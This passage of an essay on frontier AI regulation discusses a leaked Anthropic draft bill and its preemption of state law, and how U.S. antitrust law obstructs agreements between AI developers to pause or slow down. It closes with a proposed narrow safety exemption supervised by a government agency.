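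Amodei's proposals would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so most small companies would be unaffected. The leader would also lose something from a waiting period, because the company that has just built the best model gains the most from using it to build the next, and its followers could catch up while it waited. The burden would fall hardest on a newcomer with little money that was about to reach the frontier. Legislators could reduce that burden by funding the testing with a levy on revenue.

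The economist Alex Tabarrok, as summarised by UA.News, gives a different reply. He argues that real capture happens over years and mostly behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are largely wary of the industry. His description of a public debate fits the September and November essays better than it fits Anthropic's activity in Congress between them.

In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting leaked to the press. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an immediate danger that the model would cause over $1 billion of damage, or kill or seriously injure over 50 people. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. An Anthropic policy official soon said the company would revise the part about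 state law.

Six weeks later Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states could exceed, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both positions. Critics may prefer to judge Anthropic by the earlier document, because the company did not expect them to see it. Anthropic could answer them by publishing the next bill it takes to Congress.

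### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

If two developers are in an assurance game, the obvious solution is to agree on a common pace, but in the United States that could be illegal. Amodei wrote in September that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper, reached a similar conclusion and named antitrust law as a particular obstacle.

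The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to restrict what they produce, and an agreement to delay better models looks similar. Customers would wait longer for a better product, and the companies would feel less pressure to cut prices.

A good motive may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered the case of an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court ruled that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Regulators also have reason to be wary of rivals who cooperate over safety. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers, which had been sharing patents on devices to reduce exhaust fumes. It accused them of using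 the arrangement to delay fitting the devices, and the carmakers settled.

Shared safety testing is easier to defend under antitrust law. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each remained free to decide what to build, when to release it and what to charge. Testing also gives customers better information. Since 1984, federal law has required courts to weigh the benefits of joint research against any harm to competition, and has limited the damages that registered research ventures can face. The companies could still face antitrust claims if they used testing meetings to exchange prices or launch dates.

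*Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways for developers to stop when a model proves dangerous, with different legal risks. In the first, each developer decides for itself under public pressure, which is the safest legally because there is no agreement. In the second, developers promise one another to pause, which carries the most legal risk. In the third, they all use one auditor and agree to stop if any model fails the auditor's tests. The auditor can keep each developer's secrets from the others, but the developers have still made an agreement. In the fourth, the law requires developers to test and pause, so they don't need an agreement.

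Antitrust law therefore makes it harder for developers to use the conditional promises that would suit an assurance game. A company may announce that it will wait six weeks, but if it promises to wait as long as its main rival does, a regulator could see that as an invitation to form a cartel. Two companies may lawfully publish similar statements on the same day, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, if each acted independently. Private messages coordinating the statements could be evidence of an agreement.

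Congress could exempt agreements made for safety. Supporters can argue that the present law blocks cooperation that would benefit every party, including the public, and that a developer willing to slow down only if others do has no lawful way to arrange it. Opponents can point to the carmakers and argue that companies allowed to discuss how fast to improve their products could easily start dividing up the market, and that an outsider would struggle to tell a pause for safety from one meant to save money.

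A narrower exemption might meet both concerns. A government agency could approve each agreement for a fixed period, forbid any discussion of prices or customers, and cancel the approval if the promised safety work was not done. Embedded evaluators could report compliance to the agency, so each company would learn whether its rival had kept to the limit without seeing how the rival trains its models. The companies can legally lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has protected joint appeals to government since 1961. Until such a law passes, each company can lawfully slow down only on its own and hope that the others notice.
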